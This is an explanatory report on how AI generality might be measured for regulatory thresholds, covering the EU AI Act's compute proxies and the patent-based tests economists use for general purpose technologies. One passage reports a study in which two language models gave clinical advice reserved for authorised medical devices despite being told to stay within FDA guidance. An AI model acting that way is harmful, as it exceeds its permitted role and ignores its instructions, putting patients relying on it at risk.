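# Measuring how general an AI system is for regulatory thresholds

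## Why does the law need to know how general an AI system is?

In AI regulation, generality means the range of tasks that a single AI model can perform. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on the developers of "general-purpose AI models", and governments elsewhere have begun to write rules for the same kind of model. ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose model, which can translate, draft contracts, write computer code and answer questions about symptoms, while a chess program only plays chess. Many models fall somewhere between these two, and the Act contains no method for measuring how general a model is.

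Researchers and officials have tried several ways to measure how general an AI system is. Economists took up a related question long before chatbots, when they studied general purpose technologies such as electricity, which many sectors use, which keep improving and which lead to further inventions. They count patents and job postings, and look for gains that spread from one industry to another. Computer scientists test a model in many subjects. Regulators have mostly counted the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

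### Models and systems

A model is the product of training. It consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, with which a computer turns an input into an output. During training the computer adjusts the parameters again and again until the outputs fit the examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* of April 2025, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling either one about doubles the compute. (The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.)

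A system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model is a component of a system but not a system on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses OpenAI's GPT models. Other companies can build and sell thousands of systems that use the same model.

### Rules that start from a purpose

Under product safety law, a regulator usually starts from what a product is for. The maker of a medical device states its intended purpose, the regulator classifies the device on that basis, and the maker must then show that the device does that job safely. *AI Model Registries* (2024) lists official registers of medical devices, pesticides, clinical trials and chemicals that require developers to state a purpose or intended use, because administrators can work out the likely risks from it.

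CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that EU legislators took the concept of intended purpose from product safety law into the AI Act. In the Act, it means the use that the provider (roughly, the company that develops a system or has it developed) intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission explains that a system counts as high-risk if it falls under one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act. Law firm Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that intended purpose is generally the key criterion for that classification.

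This approach works especially well for credit scoring. A lender trains a model on some of its past borrowers' repayment records, then checks the model's predictions against records it held back. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a model has one task, the evaluator knows what to measure and which inputs the model will receive, and a second evaluator can repeat the test.

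Little of this applies to a language model. Its developer trains it to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text, and that objective doesn't indicate whether someone will later use the model for children's stories, loan decisions or legal drafting. Evaluators instead rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, meant to reveal broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between those abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

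The mismatch has drawn most comment in medicine. Under EU law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that a general tool therefore does not become a medical device merely because a doctor uses it as one, and that this holds for ChatGPT even though it can answer medical questions. The position in the United States is similar. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested two popular language models, neither of which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised to support clinical decisions. Both readily gave advice that only an authorised device may give, even when told to stay within the FDA's guidelines. Two models from 2024 are poor evidence of how current ones behave, but the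 legal gap does not depend on how often a model gives such advice. A developer can disclaim clinical use even as the public relies more and more on general models for health decisions, a trend noted in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

A company that wants approval for a medical product may adapt a general model to one clinical task and state that task as the product's purpose. The model still has its other abilities, and *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that these conflict with how EU medical device law expects providers to manage risk.

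The first draft of the AI Act did not include general-purpose models, according to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. ChatGPT's popularity then surprised EU legislators in 2023, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The legislators added a chapter for the models themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the reasoning: many companies build on one model and cannot meet their own duties unless they understand what it can do and where it fails, and its developer is the obvious party to tell them.

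The Act's rules for systems therefore depend on the context of use, while its rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the model ends up doing, a contrast that the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* draws explicitly. But a rule that ignores use needs some other property to mark out the models it covers, and the legislators chose generality. (Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and impacts, which is a dispute about where the risk lies.)

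### What the AI Act requires of a general-purpose model

Point 63 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's official text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is competent at "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, but it exempts models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

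The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, the computer hides a word in a sentence, the model guesses it, and the computer checks the guess against the hidden word. The Act introduces this phrase with "including where", so it describes a typical case rather than a requirement.

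The two remaining tests are both matters of degree. The first depends on how much generality counts as "significant". The second requires a count of tasks, a rule for when two tasks are distinct, and a standard of competence. Translation from French and translation from German could be two tasks, one task, or a small part of a single task called writing. By dividing tasks more or less finely, a developer can make almost any model look broad or a chatbot look narrow.

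Three recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, offer some help, though they pull in different directions:

- **Recital 97** looks to function. It asks for a definition based on a model's "key functional characteristics", above all its generality and its ability to perform many tasks.
- **Recital 98** looks to size. Models with at least a billion parameters, which developers have trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered" general.
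- **Recital 99** looks to output. Large generative models are the typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks.

A billion-parameter model built for a single job would meet the size criterion but not the functional one. The size criterion is also incomplete because, as the AI Office noted, the recital does not define "a large amount of data."

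The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that the definition "does not set out specific criteria" that developers can use to assess their own models, and it judged a precise list of tasks "not feasible". Three months earlier, the AI Office had considered benchmarks and found them "still too immature" for reliable classification. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) noted that the Act does not even define "AI model". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, could have fixed the wording but left point 63 unchanged. It did rewrite the definition of a safety component, again relying on intended purpose.

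### Proxies and their errors

A regulator that cannot measure what it cares about can choose a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for it. The Commission chose training compute and the kind of output a model produces. Under its guidelines, it presumes that a model is general if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from a text description. A trigger is a measured condition that brings a legal duty into force, and its threshold is the value at which it takes effect. Here compute is part of the trigger, and 10^23 FLOP is the threshold.

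A threshold can include a model that it should exclude, or exclude one that it should include. The European Commission, which concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy", illustrates the first error with a speech transcription model trained using ten times the threshold amount of compute. The model meets the criterion because it also generates text, but it can only transcribe speech.

An example of a miss comes from the AI Office's consultation draft, in which the presumption covered only models that generate text or images. The AI Office imagined a model that handles only speech but performs about as wide a range of tasks, about as well, as general-purpose text models. The office thought this model should count as general, but the presumption did not cover it. In the final guidelines, the Commission added speech to the list of outputs. This fixed the miss but wrongly caught other models,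 including one that only reads text aloud and a music generator that sings lyrics. Moving the boundary of a proxy to fix one kind of error will often cause the other kind.

The Commission makes exceptions to the threshold, excluding models above it that lack real breadth and including models below it that have real breadth. This is sensible, but anyone who invokes an exception has to show how general the model is, and the proxy was meant to avoid that measurement. The guidelines also do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 3 means.

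### Two decisions

A measure of generality might serve either of two decisions, and they call for different things.

The law needs to know how general a model is partly to decide whether it belongs to the general-purpose class at all. If it does, the developer must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer who releases the model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties.

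The other decision is whether a general-purpose model belongs in the Act's stricter tier, for models "with systemic risk". Developers in this tier must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce Union-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemption does not apply to them. A model enters the tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges to have equivalent impact, based on evaluations, the number of users or access to tools.

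Whether a model belongs to the class depends only on what it can do, while whether it belongs to the stricter tier depends on how it compares with the best models of the day. The same model could in principle belong to the tier one year and not three years later. A small, cheap model may do many things passably, which is enough for the class but far from enough for the tier. A test that separates a chatbot from a transcription tool may therefore be useless for separating last year's chatbot from this year's. A developer whose model is wrongly placed in the class has to do paperwork, but one whose model is wrongly placed in the tier has to carry out a programme of evaluations and security measures.

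### Definitions outside the EU

Other governments have not solved the problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) surveys places that regulate advanced AI without hosting a leading developer. They include the EU, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. The researchers found 101 relevant laws, guidelines and strategies, 42 of which define general-purpose AI or something close to it, and extracted 52 definitions.

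They then checked each definition for six features: large scale, ability to perform a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced capability, and potential for high impact. Just over two thirds of the definitions leave out the variety of tasks, which is what generality means, and instead describe breadth by listing types of content. Eighteen have none of the six features, because they define "generative AI" by what it produces. Such a definition may still cover mostly the right models, because many large text generators are also versatile. But it can't distinguish the transcription model from a chatbot, since both produce text.

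Precise definitions are also rarest in binding instruments, where they would matter most. Of the twenty in the survey, five define the class they govern. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical capability trigger, and none of South Korea's four definitions mentions a variety of tasks. Only the EU has all six features, but Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based the list partly on the EU's own Act, which makes its full score less meaningful. They also chose their jurisdictions by judgement rather than at random, and warn against generalising from them.

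### Three kinds of breadth

The question is difficult partly because "general" can refer to three different properties. Breadth of competence is the range of tasks a model can do well. Breadth of use is the range of sectors or occupations in which people use it. Breadth of effect is the range of sectors whose productivity or inventions change because of it.

Suppose a company sells the transcription model from the Commission's example to hospitals, courts, newspapers, universities and call centres. In most of them, it only saves somebody an hour of typing. In the courts, where appeals used to wait months for a transcript, judges now get through far more cases. The model's breadth of competence is tiny because it does one task. Its breadth of use is wide, but its breadth of effect is one sector. An evaluator who tested the model would call it narrow, while someone who counted the industries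 among its customers would call it general, and both would have measured correctly.

Conversely, a model can have great breadth of competence but no breadth of use or effect. This is true of a powerful chatbot model that a developer has just finished training and has not shown to anyone outside the company.

Reach, meaning how many people or businesses use a model, is a separate property. The Act refers to it in its definition of systemic risk. A homework helper with fifty million pupils has enormous reach but hardly any breadth of use. Economists who ask whether something is a general purpose technology look mainly at use and effect, whereas Article 3(63) concerns competence, because its definition depends on what a model "is capable of" doing. Timing also matters, because under Recital 97 a developer's duties begin once the model is on the market, when it may not yet have any users outside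 the company.

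## How do economists use patents to test whether a technology is general purpose?

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general purpose technology" in the 1990s. The Economist's *The AI boom* traces the three features of such a technology to their 1995 article: it is widely used, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. The usual examples are steam power, electricity and the computer. Economists often shorten the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the name of OpenAI's models.

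Economists became interested in general purpose technologies because they might help explain growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast them with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were still installing it. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster. A general purpose technology raises growth for longer because people in other industries keep finding new uses for it.

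Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's article was theoretical and did not provide a test for whether a particular technology is general purpose. Later researchers mostly used patents. Patent offices sort inventions by technology, their records go back to the nineteenth century, and modern patents list the earlier patents they build on.

### What a citation records

A US patent lists earlier patents, known as citations. If patent B cites patent A, then A describes existing knowledge that B builds on and cannot claim. Applicants have a legal duty to disclose the earlier work they know about, but the patent examiner decides which citations go on the final list. Economists use citations to trace how knowledge passes from one inventor to another. These citations are a rough measure, since an examiner or a lawyer may add a patent that the inventor has never read.

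Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, worked out what each feature of a general purpose technology ought to look like in these records:

- If a technology is pervasive, patents from many different fields should cite it.
- If it keeps improving, it should also collect a large number of citations from its own field, as later inventors refine it, and those later patents should attract citations in turn.
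- If it leads to further inventions, patenting should grow quickly in the fields that cite it.

They also expected citations to arrive later than average, because such a technology can take decades to spread through an economy.

### The patent generality index

Pervasiveness is the feature with the best-known measure. To calculate the patent generality index, a researcher takes all the later patents that cite a given patent, sorts them by technology class, and works out each class's share of the total. The index is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

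G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

Here s₁ is the share of citations that come from the first class, s₂ the share from the second, and so on for all k classes. The sum of squares is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. If every citation comes from one class, the sum is 1 and G is 0. If the citations fall evenly across k classes, G is 1 − 1/k, which approaches 1 as k rises.

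Suppose ten later patents cite a patent on a new resin. Five are in plastics, three in adhesives and two in surgery. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their squares, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, add up to 0.38. Subtracting this from 1 gives the resin patent a score of 0.62. This is also the probability that two citations drawn at random, with replacement, come from different classes.

Putting the first citation back creates a bias, because the second draw can pick the same citation, which always matches itself. This happens one time in ten for a patent with ten citations, but one time in a hundred for a patent with a hundred. A patent with few citations therefore gets a lower score than one with many, even if inventors in the same mix of fields use both. A patent with two citations cannot score above 0.5, even if they come from unrelated fields.

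Bronwyn Hall's correction multiplies the score by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. The resin has 10 citations, so its score rises from 0.62 to 0.62 × 10/9, or 0.69. This is the probability that two different citations, picked at random, belong to different classes. For a patent with 200 citations, the correction makes almost no difference.

The corrected score is right on average, but it can be far off for a single patent. With two citations, it is 0 if both fall in the same class and 1 if they don't. With one citation it is undefined, and Hall and Trajtenberg left out patents with fewer than two citations, about a quarter of the total. For these reasons, economists usually compare averages over hundreds or thousands of patents.

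The index captures one part of breadth of effect. It reflects how many fields have inventors who built on a patent, which may differ from how many industries bought the product.

### Three million patents

Hall and Trajtenberg started with about three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999 and the citations they received between 1975 and 2002. They expected the patents behind a general purpose technology to be among the most cited, so for each year they kept only patents with more than three times as many citations as the patent at the 99th percentile. The cutoff ranged from 63 to 180 citations; fewer than one patent in a thousand receives more than 100. The filter left 780 patents with about 160,000 citations in total.

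The patents that stood out varied with the measure. When the researchers ranked the patents by generality alone, chemicals took the most places in the top twenty, between six and ten depending on how they defined the classes, and computing took at most two. When they ranked the patents by growth in the classes that cited them, computing and communications took eighteen of the twenty places. The patents with the longest citation delays came mostly from older, slower fields such as packaging.

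Hall and Trajtenberg then combined three of the measures, selecting patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on each of them: the patent's own generality, the generality of the patents that cited it, and the growth of its class over the following five years. Twenty patents qualified, and eighteen of them concerned information and communication technology. Of those eighteen, seven were for object-oriented or windows-based software and four were for internet commerce and communication. The other two patents were for a process for dissolving polymers, which is useful in papermaking and sewage treatment, and a surgical stitch that the body absorbs. Hall and Trajtenberg concluded that the general purpose technology of the 1980s and 1990s was the set of inventions that let computers work together over a network and interact with their users. They called the exercise "a qualified success".

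The answer is plausible, but it depends heavily on the growth requirement. Data-processing classes dominated the list of fast-growing patent classes in all three periods that Hall and Trajtenberg examined, so any test that requires fast growth will favour computing. Some of that growth also had little to do with technology. They point out that from the mid-1980s some large semiconductor firms built up stocks of patents to fend off lawsuits and bargain over licences.

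One of the twenty also shows that a patent may be only loosely related to the technology it seems to represent. In 1983, Charles Freeny applied for a patent on a system for copying information onto physical objects at the point of sale. A later owner asserted it against companies including Microsoft and Apple, and it appears in the results as an internet commerce patent, although Freeny was probably not thinking of the internet. Hall and Trajtenberg therefore treat their twenty patents as signs that a technology is spreading and do not argue that the patents are its source.

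### Electricity

One way to check a measure is to apply it to a case where people already agree on the answer, and electricity seems ideal. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the sharp rise in US manufacturing productivity after the First World War to a new kind of factory built around the electric dynamo. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also used the electric motor as an example of a general purpose technology.

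Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) used patents to test whether electricity was a general purpose technology, and concluded that it was not on the conventional definitions. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007) describes their method. Moser and Nicholas divided a sample of US patents from the 1920s into electricity, chemicals, mechanical and other, and looked at the citations these patents received between 1976 and 2002. The electricity patents were broader in scope and more original when granted, where originality meant citing fewer earlier patents. But they had lower generality scores than the other groups, received fewer later citations, and stopped being cited sooner. Chemicals met the criteria at least as well as electricity did.

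Kander and colleagues blame the method, arguing that once a technology is general enough, it becomes common knowledge and inventors no longer need to cite it. For example, the designer of a modern lamp does not cite a lighting patent from the 1880s. If this is right, the index will do worst on the most successful technologies, at least over long periods. The objection is hard to dismiss because every citation in the test came about half a century or more after the patent.

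Economists also dispute which patents count as electrical. Of the ten most general patents in their sample, Moser and Nicholas classed two as electricity inventions and noted that two more used electricity as a power source. Counting those as well would double electricity's total. Another dispute concerns a highly general patent for an electrical contact made from a silver and copper alloy that resists heat and arcing. Moser and Nicholas stressed the chemical discovery behind it. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that a contact is part of electrical technology whatever it is made of. They add that Moser and Nicholas, for lack of data, left out computers and communications, two of the largest applications of electricity.

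Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, got the opposite result by dropping the late citations. The study used measures from patents of the period itself, 1860 to 1930, and found that electricity met all the criteria. Electrical and electronic inventions rose from about 2 per cent of US patents in 1860 to almost 10 per cent in 1930. Petralia also notes that Moser and Nicholas sampled only patents owned by publicly traded companies.

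Electricity can therefore pass or fail, depending on which patents a researcher picks and how long afterwards the citations come. It is also less certain than it looks that electricity is a general purpose technology. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturers' use of electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity. Kander and colleagues found a narrower gain in Sweden, where electrification raised the value that machinery and chemical firms produced per unit of energy.

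Despite these disputes about productivity, there is little doubt that electricity was widely used. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, judged that American industry adopted it more broadly than it later adopted information technology. They measured adoption directly, using the share of horsepower that came from electric motors and the share of firms' capital that consisted of computers and related equipment. The patent index did not capture how broadly electricity was used.

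### Nanotechnology

By contrast, nanotechnology, which works with materials on a scale of 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, scored surprisingly high. In *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, Graham and Iacopetta (2008) calculated average generality scores for US patents in five-year groups from 1976 to 2005. Nanotechnology scored higher than information technology in every group. For patents from 1991 to 1995, the averages were 0.55 for nanotechnology, 0.48 for information technology, and 0.41 for all patents together.

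Graham and Iacopetta took this as strong evidence that nanotechnology is pervasive. But it is hard to believe that nanotechnology mattered to more of the economy than computers did in the 1990s, and the figures suggest why the index ranked it higher.

The index measures how evenly citations are spread across classes, regardless of how many there are. A patent with 20 citations from one class and 80 from another scores 0.32, and so does a patent with 40 and 160. Graham and Iacopetta measured volume separately. For each of 424 patent classes, they calculated the share of new patents that cited at least one nanotechnology patent. They did the same for information technology and for combustion engines, which they chose for their close ties to a single industry, car making. In the classes that ranked near the top for each technology, the share reached about 9 per cent for nanotechnology, 25 per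 cent for engines and 80 per cent for information technology. Nanotechnology had a small influence on many fields, and by volume it was well behind engines.

Whether information technology ranks above nanotechnology also depends on what counts as information technology. The 0.48 comes from a broad list of computing and communications classes. Graham and Iacopetta also tried a narrower list, made up mainly of software, which scored higher than nanotechnology in all six periods, though only barely in 1991 to 1995.

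It is also hard to decide which patents count as nanotechnology. Graham and Iacopetta used three definitions: a US Patent Office class, a European Patent Office class, and a keyword search developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Nearly 20,000 patents met at least one definition, but only 576 met all three. The three groups still had almost identical scores for 1991 to 1995, which suggests that the high score did not depend on the choice of definition.

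Nanotechnology may also have scored well because, like the chemicals that scored highly in the other two studies, it consists largely of new materials. An inventor who uses a new material in a bandage or a battery has good reason to cite the patent on it, but one whose machine runs on electricity has no reason to cite patents on electrical power. The index may therefore favour technologies that become ingredients in other inventions over those that people use as tools or sources of power.

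### The effect of how classes are drawn

The score also depends on how broad the technology classes are. In the resin example, suppose the patent office had put plastics and adhesives in a single chemicals class. Eight of the ten citations would then come from chemicals and two from surgery, and the score would drop from 0.62 to 0.32, although neither the resin nor the patents that cite it have changed.

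Real classification systems are uneven in this way. In the US system, organic compounds take up a series of classes that Hall and Trajtenberg describe as essentially one large class, while some branches of physics have only one class. This raises the scores of chemical patents. The index also treats all classes as equally far apart, so a citation from a neighbouring branch of chemistry counts as much as one from surgery.

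To test how much the choice of classification system mattered, Hall and Trajtenberg calculated generality with five systems, which had between 36 and about 1,200 classes. The correlations between the resulting scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, but would have been close to 1 if the choice made no difference. Chemicals also scored high under the international classification, so the quirks of the American system cannot fully explain their lead.

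Two of the five systems sorted patents by industry, which is closer to what economists mean by pervasiveness. But they relied on a conversion table based on the work of Canadian examiners between 1990 and 1993, when there were few software or internet patents, so they missed the software and internet patents that the others identified.

Hall and Trajtenberg suggested giving more weight to citations between classes that rarely cite each other. Another option is to publish scores at several levels of detail, as *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) does for AI patents. This makes the problem easier to see, but someone who needs a single number still has to choose a level.

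### Late citations and missing patents

Patent citations take years to accumulate. According to Hall and Trajtenberg, more than half of the citations a patent will ever receive arrive within six years of the application, and the rest can take decades. Siemens applied for a patent on an aspect of computer architecture in 1976, and hardly anyone cited it until after it expired in 1994. It later received more than 200 citations.

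Recent patents look narrower than they are because they have had less time to be cited. In Graham and Iacopetta's data, which end in 2006, the average score for all patents falls from 0.41 for those issued between 1991 and 1995 to 0.23 for those issued between 2001 and 2005. They attribute the fall to this shorter time. Hall's correction can adjust for a small number of citations, but it cannot account for which fields will take up an invention later. If a patent's first citations come mostly from its own field, its early score will be too low even after correction.

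Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing only patents of the same age. This also helps with a slower change in citation habits. Graham and Iacopetta found that during the 1990s most fields began to receive a larger share of their citations from other fields, which alone could raise a technology's score over time. Still, Hall and Trajtenberg had hoped that patent measures would help identify general purpose technologies early in their development, when the least data is available.

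Many inventions never appear in patent records. For example, when factories replaced a central drive shaft with a separate electric motor for each machine, managers could arrange the machines in the order in which the work was done. Bekar and colleagues describe this change as one of the most important effects of electricity, and many of its elements were not patented. They also cite von Hippel's observation that companies often do better by not patenting, especially in fast-moving fields where a technology has many potential uses. One would expect to find general purpose technologies in these same conditions.

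*Cosmos 1.0* (2025) uses Wikipedia instead of patents. Its generality index is based on how often Wikipedia articles mention a technology and how many articles mention it. This approach can cover unpatented inventions and doesn't have to wait for patent citations. However, an article may mention a technology because it is famous or controversial, so the index measures something quite different from use.

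### Is the concept too loose?

Some historians think the concept of a general purpose technology has problems that arise before anyone tries to measure it with patents. Bekar and colleagues describe the objections of the economic historian Alexander Field. He points out that the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but was only a small improvement on earlier pens, while the cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably very large effects. If a concept based on generality can include the pen and exclude the gin, it may not identify the technologies that matter. Field also doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a category.

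Economists also disagree about which technologies are general purpose. Some accept only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, and others accept many more. Graham and Iacopetta would add steel. It spread into ships, machines and buildings, made new designs possible, and fell in price from £700 a ton in England in 1815 to about £7 around 1860. To include it, they had to drop one of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's requirements, that the technology perform a single generic function, such as the rotary motion of a steam engine.

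Bekar and colleagues defend the concept by tightening its definition. They list six characteristics, one of which is that the technology has no close substitutes. This rules out the felt-tipped pen, since a person without one can use another kind of pen. As for the cotton gin, they reply that, under the theory, a technology can have large effects without being general purpose. They concede that some cases will be borderline, but point out that economists also use categories such as monopolies and capital-intensive industries, even though real firms vary by degree.

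They also leave economic growth out of the definition, so whether a general purpose technology raises growth remains an open question. Lasers, for example, have all six characteristics but never disrupted the economy, because they fitted easily into the way it already worked. On this view, electricity would still qualify even if Ristuccia and Solomou are right about productivity.

This is a reasonable defence of the concept as a tool for theory, but it makes the concept harder to measure, because someone has to judge whether a substitute is close and whether a technology needs many uses or only wide use. Bekar and colleagues prefer the looser condition of wide use, so they include the three-masted sailing ship, which had few uses but carried goods for much of the economy.

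Bekar and colleagues also argue that patent data can support the claim that a technology is general purpose but can never refute it, because the missing evidence may be somewhere nobody has looked. Historians can accept a test that never rules a technology out, but regulators would find it much less useful, since some developers need to know that a rule does not apply to them. The definition also doesn't specify when a technology becomes general purpose. According to Bekar and colleagues, the electronic computer was clearly not a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but people can reasonably disagree about when it became one.

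## What do patents and job postings say about AI?

Before economists can apply these patent tests to AI, they have to decide which patents are about AI. Patent offices have classes for engines and organic compounds, but AI inventions are scattered across many classes. In *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022, final version 2025), Kerstin Hötte and three co-authors compared four ways of finding AI patents among US patents granted between 1990 and 2019.

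### Four definitions of an AI patent

- The keyword method searches the text of each patent for a list of about 40 terms, such as "neural network" and "robot".
- The science method counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one research paper in the field of AI.
- The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, combines search terms with patent classification codes.
- The US Patent and Trademark Office trained a machine learning program on examples of AI patents and other patents, then used it to label the rest.

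AI made up about 3 per cent of the US patents granted in 2019 by the narrowest of these definitions, and nearly 17 per cent by the broadest.

The four lists contain about 732,000 different patents, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.4 per cent, are on every list. The overlap is small partly because the keyword list is short. Even if the other three lists had included every patent on it, the overlap would have been only about 7 per cent. But fewer than one in five keyword patents are on all the other lists, so the methods also find different kinds of invention. For example, drug manufacturers own about 17 per cent of the patents on the science list and about 1 per cent of those on each of the others.

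Small changes in how researchers apply a method can also change how many patents it finds. The keyword method found 67,000 patents in *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, but 54,000 in the final article.

### Growth, generality and complementarity

Hötte and her co-authors then tested each list for three features of a general purpose technology. They measured growth by the yearly increase in the number of AI patents, generality by the spread of the later patents that cite them, and complementarity by the number of technology classes the patent office assigns to each AI patent. For example, a patent on a camera system that guides a harvester might belong to both computing and agriculture.

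| Method | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Average yearly growth | Generality index | Classes per patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 12% | 0.81 | 1.67 |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 15% | 0.77 | 1.64 |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 14% | 0.76 | 1.64 |
| US patent office | 595,047 | 13% | 0.73 | 1.43 |

The four lists show similar average growth rates but differ for the 2010s, when growth sped up on the keyword and WIPO lists and was slower on the other two. A researcher who used only one list could report a boom or a slowdown, depending on the list.

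The generality scores can't be compared with the much lower 0.55 that Graham and Iacopetta found for nanotechnology, because the two studies calculated their scores differently. Graham and Iacopetta scored each patent and took the average, whereas Hötte and colleagues pooled all the citations to a group of patents and calculated a single score. Suppose only surgical patents cite one AI patent and only farming patents cite another, equally often. Each patent scores 0 on its own, but the pair scores 0.5. Pooling therefore gives a varied collection of patents a high score, even if each patent is narrow. When Hötte and colleagues pooled all US patents, the score was higher than for any of the AI lists.

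Another measure is the number of different patent classes that cite each patent. All four AI lists scored above the average for US patents. This is better evidence that individual AI inventions spread widely, although a patent with more citations will tend to be cited by more classes.

The researchers concluded that AI has the features of a general purpose technology on all four definitions, most strongly on the keyword list and least strongly on the patent office's. However, they set no threshold for how strong those features had to be, and growth in patents is common in computing. A stricter comparison gave the conclusion some support, since AI patents grew significantly faster than patents in general. The keyword list also has an advantage over the other definitions because its terms come from areas of AI that were already fashionable. Hötte and colleagues accept that its high scores may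 reflect a short-term trend.

All four methods support the statement that AI is a general purpose technology, which should give a regulator some confidence. But they disagree about which inventions count as AI, so they don't settle what to regulate. Hötte and colleagues were thinking mainly of public funding, which economists often recommend for general purpose technologies because much of the benefit goes to people other than the inventor. A fund for AI inventions could cover one new patent in thirty or one in six, depending on which method's list it used. A law that put duties on AI inventors would have the same problem, and a company could fall in or out of its scope without changing anything it makes.

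The data also end in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT.

### Patent measures without citations

In 2020, Petralia, in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, proposed three measures that do not use citations. For electric motors, they would work roughly as follows:

- **Room for improvement** is the growth in the number of motor patents.
- **Range of uses** is the number of patent classes in which the vocabulary of electric motors appears. A patent for a washing machine counts if it mentions an electric motor, even if it cites no motor patents.
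- **Complementarity** is the number of other classes, such as pumps, that the patent office assigns to the motor patents themselves.

Petralia's dataset, *GPT Indicators*, gives yearly figures for all three measures for every class in the US system since 1920.

The range-of-uses measure partly answers Kander and colleagues' objection about electricity, since a lamp designer who cites no early lighting patents will probably still use the word "electric". The words are also available as soon as the patent is available.

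The patent generality index measures how evenly citations are spread, whereas Petralia counts how many classes a technology reaches. A single patent can add a class to the count, which gives technologies with many patents an advantage. In Hötte and colleagues' results, for example, the US patent office's list reached between 70 and 90 per cent of all technology classes, more than any other list, even though its patents had the fewest classes each. A mention can also be trivial, as when a patent includes machine learning only as one of several ways to carry out a step.

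Petralia applied the measures to electricity and to computers and communications, and found both fast-growing and stagnant inventions within each. *Measuring artificial intelligence* reports Petralia's view that for a technology as scattered as AI, researchers may instead need to look for common principles in small groups of patents from many classes.

### Why use job postings?

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, wanted a test that managers could use while a technology was still new. They criticize patent methods mainly for relying on hindsight. Four of the five patent studies they reviewed depend on later citations, which are of little use until about a decade after the invention, when companies have already decided whether to invest.

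Patent-based measures have drawn other criticisms. Patents record inventions but not adoption, so a hospital's purchase of an AI system does not appear in them. Many technologies do not match a patent class. There is also no independent measure of how general purpose a technology is, so it is hard to test whether citation patterns capture it.

Job postings avoid some of these problems. A company that plans to use a new technology often has to hire people who understand it, and it may do so long before it has anything to patent. A posting also shows the employer's industry and the skills it wants.

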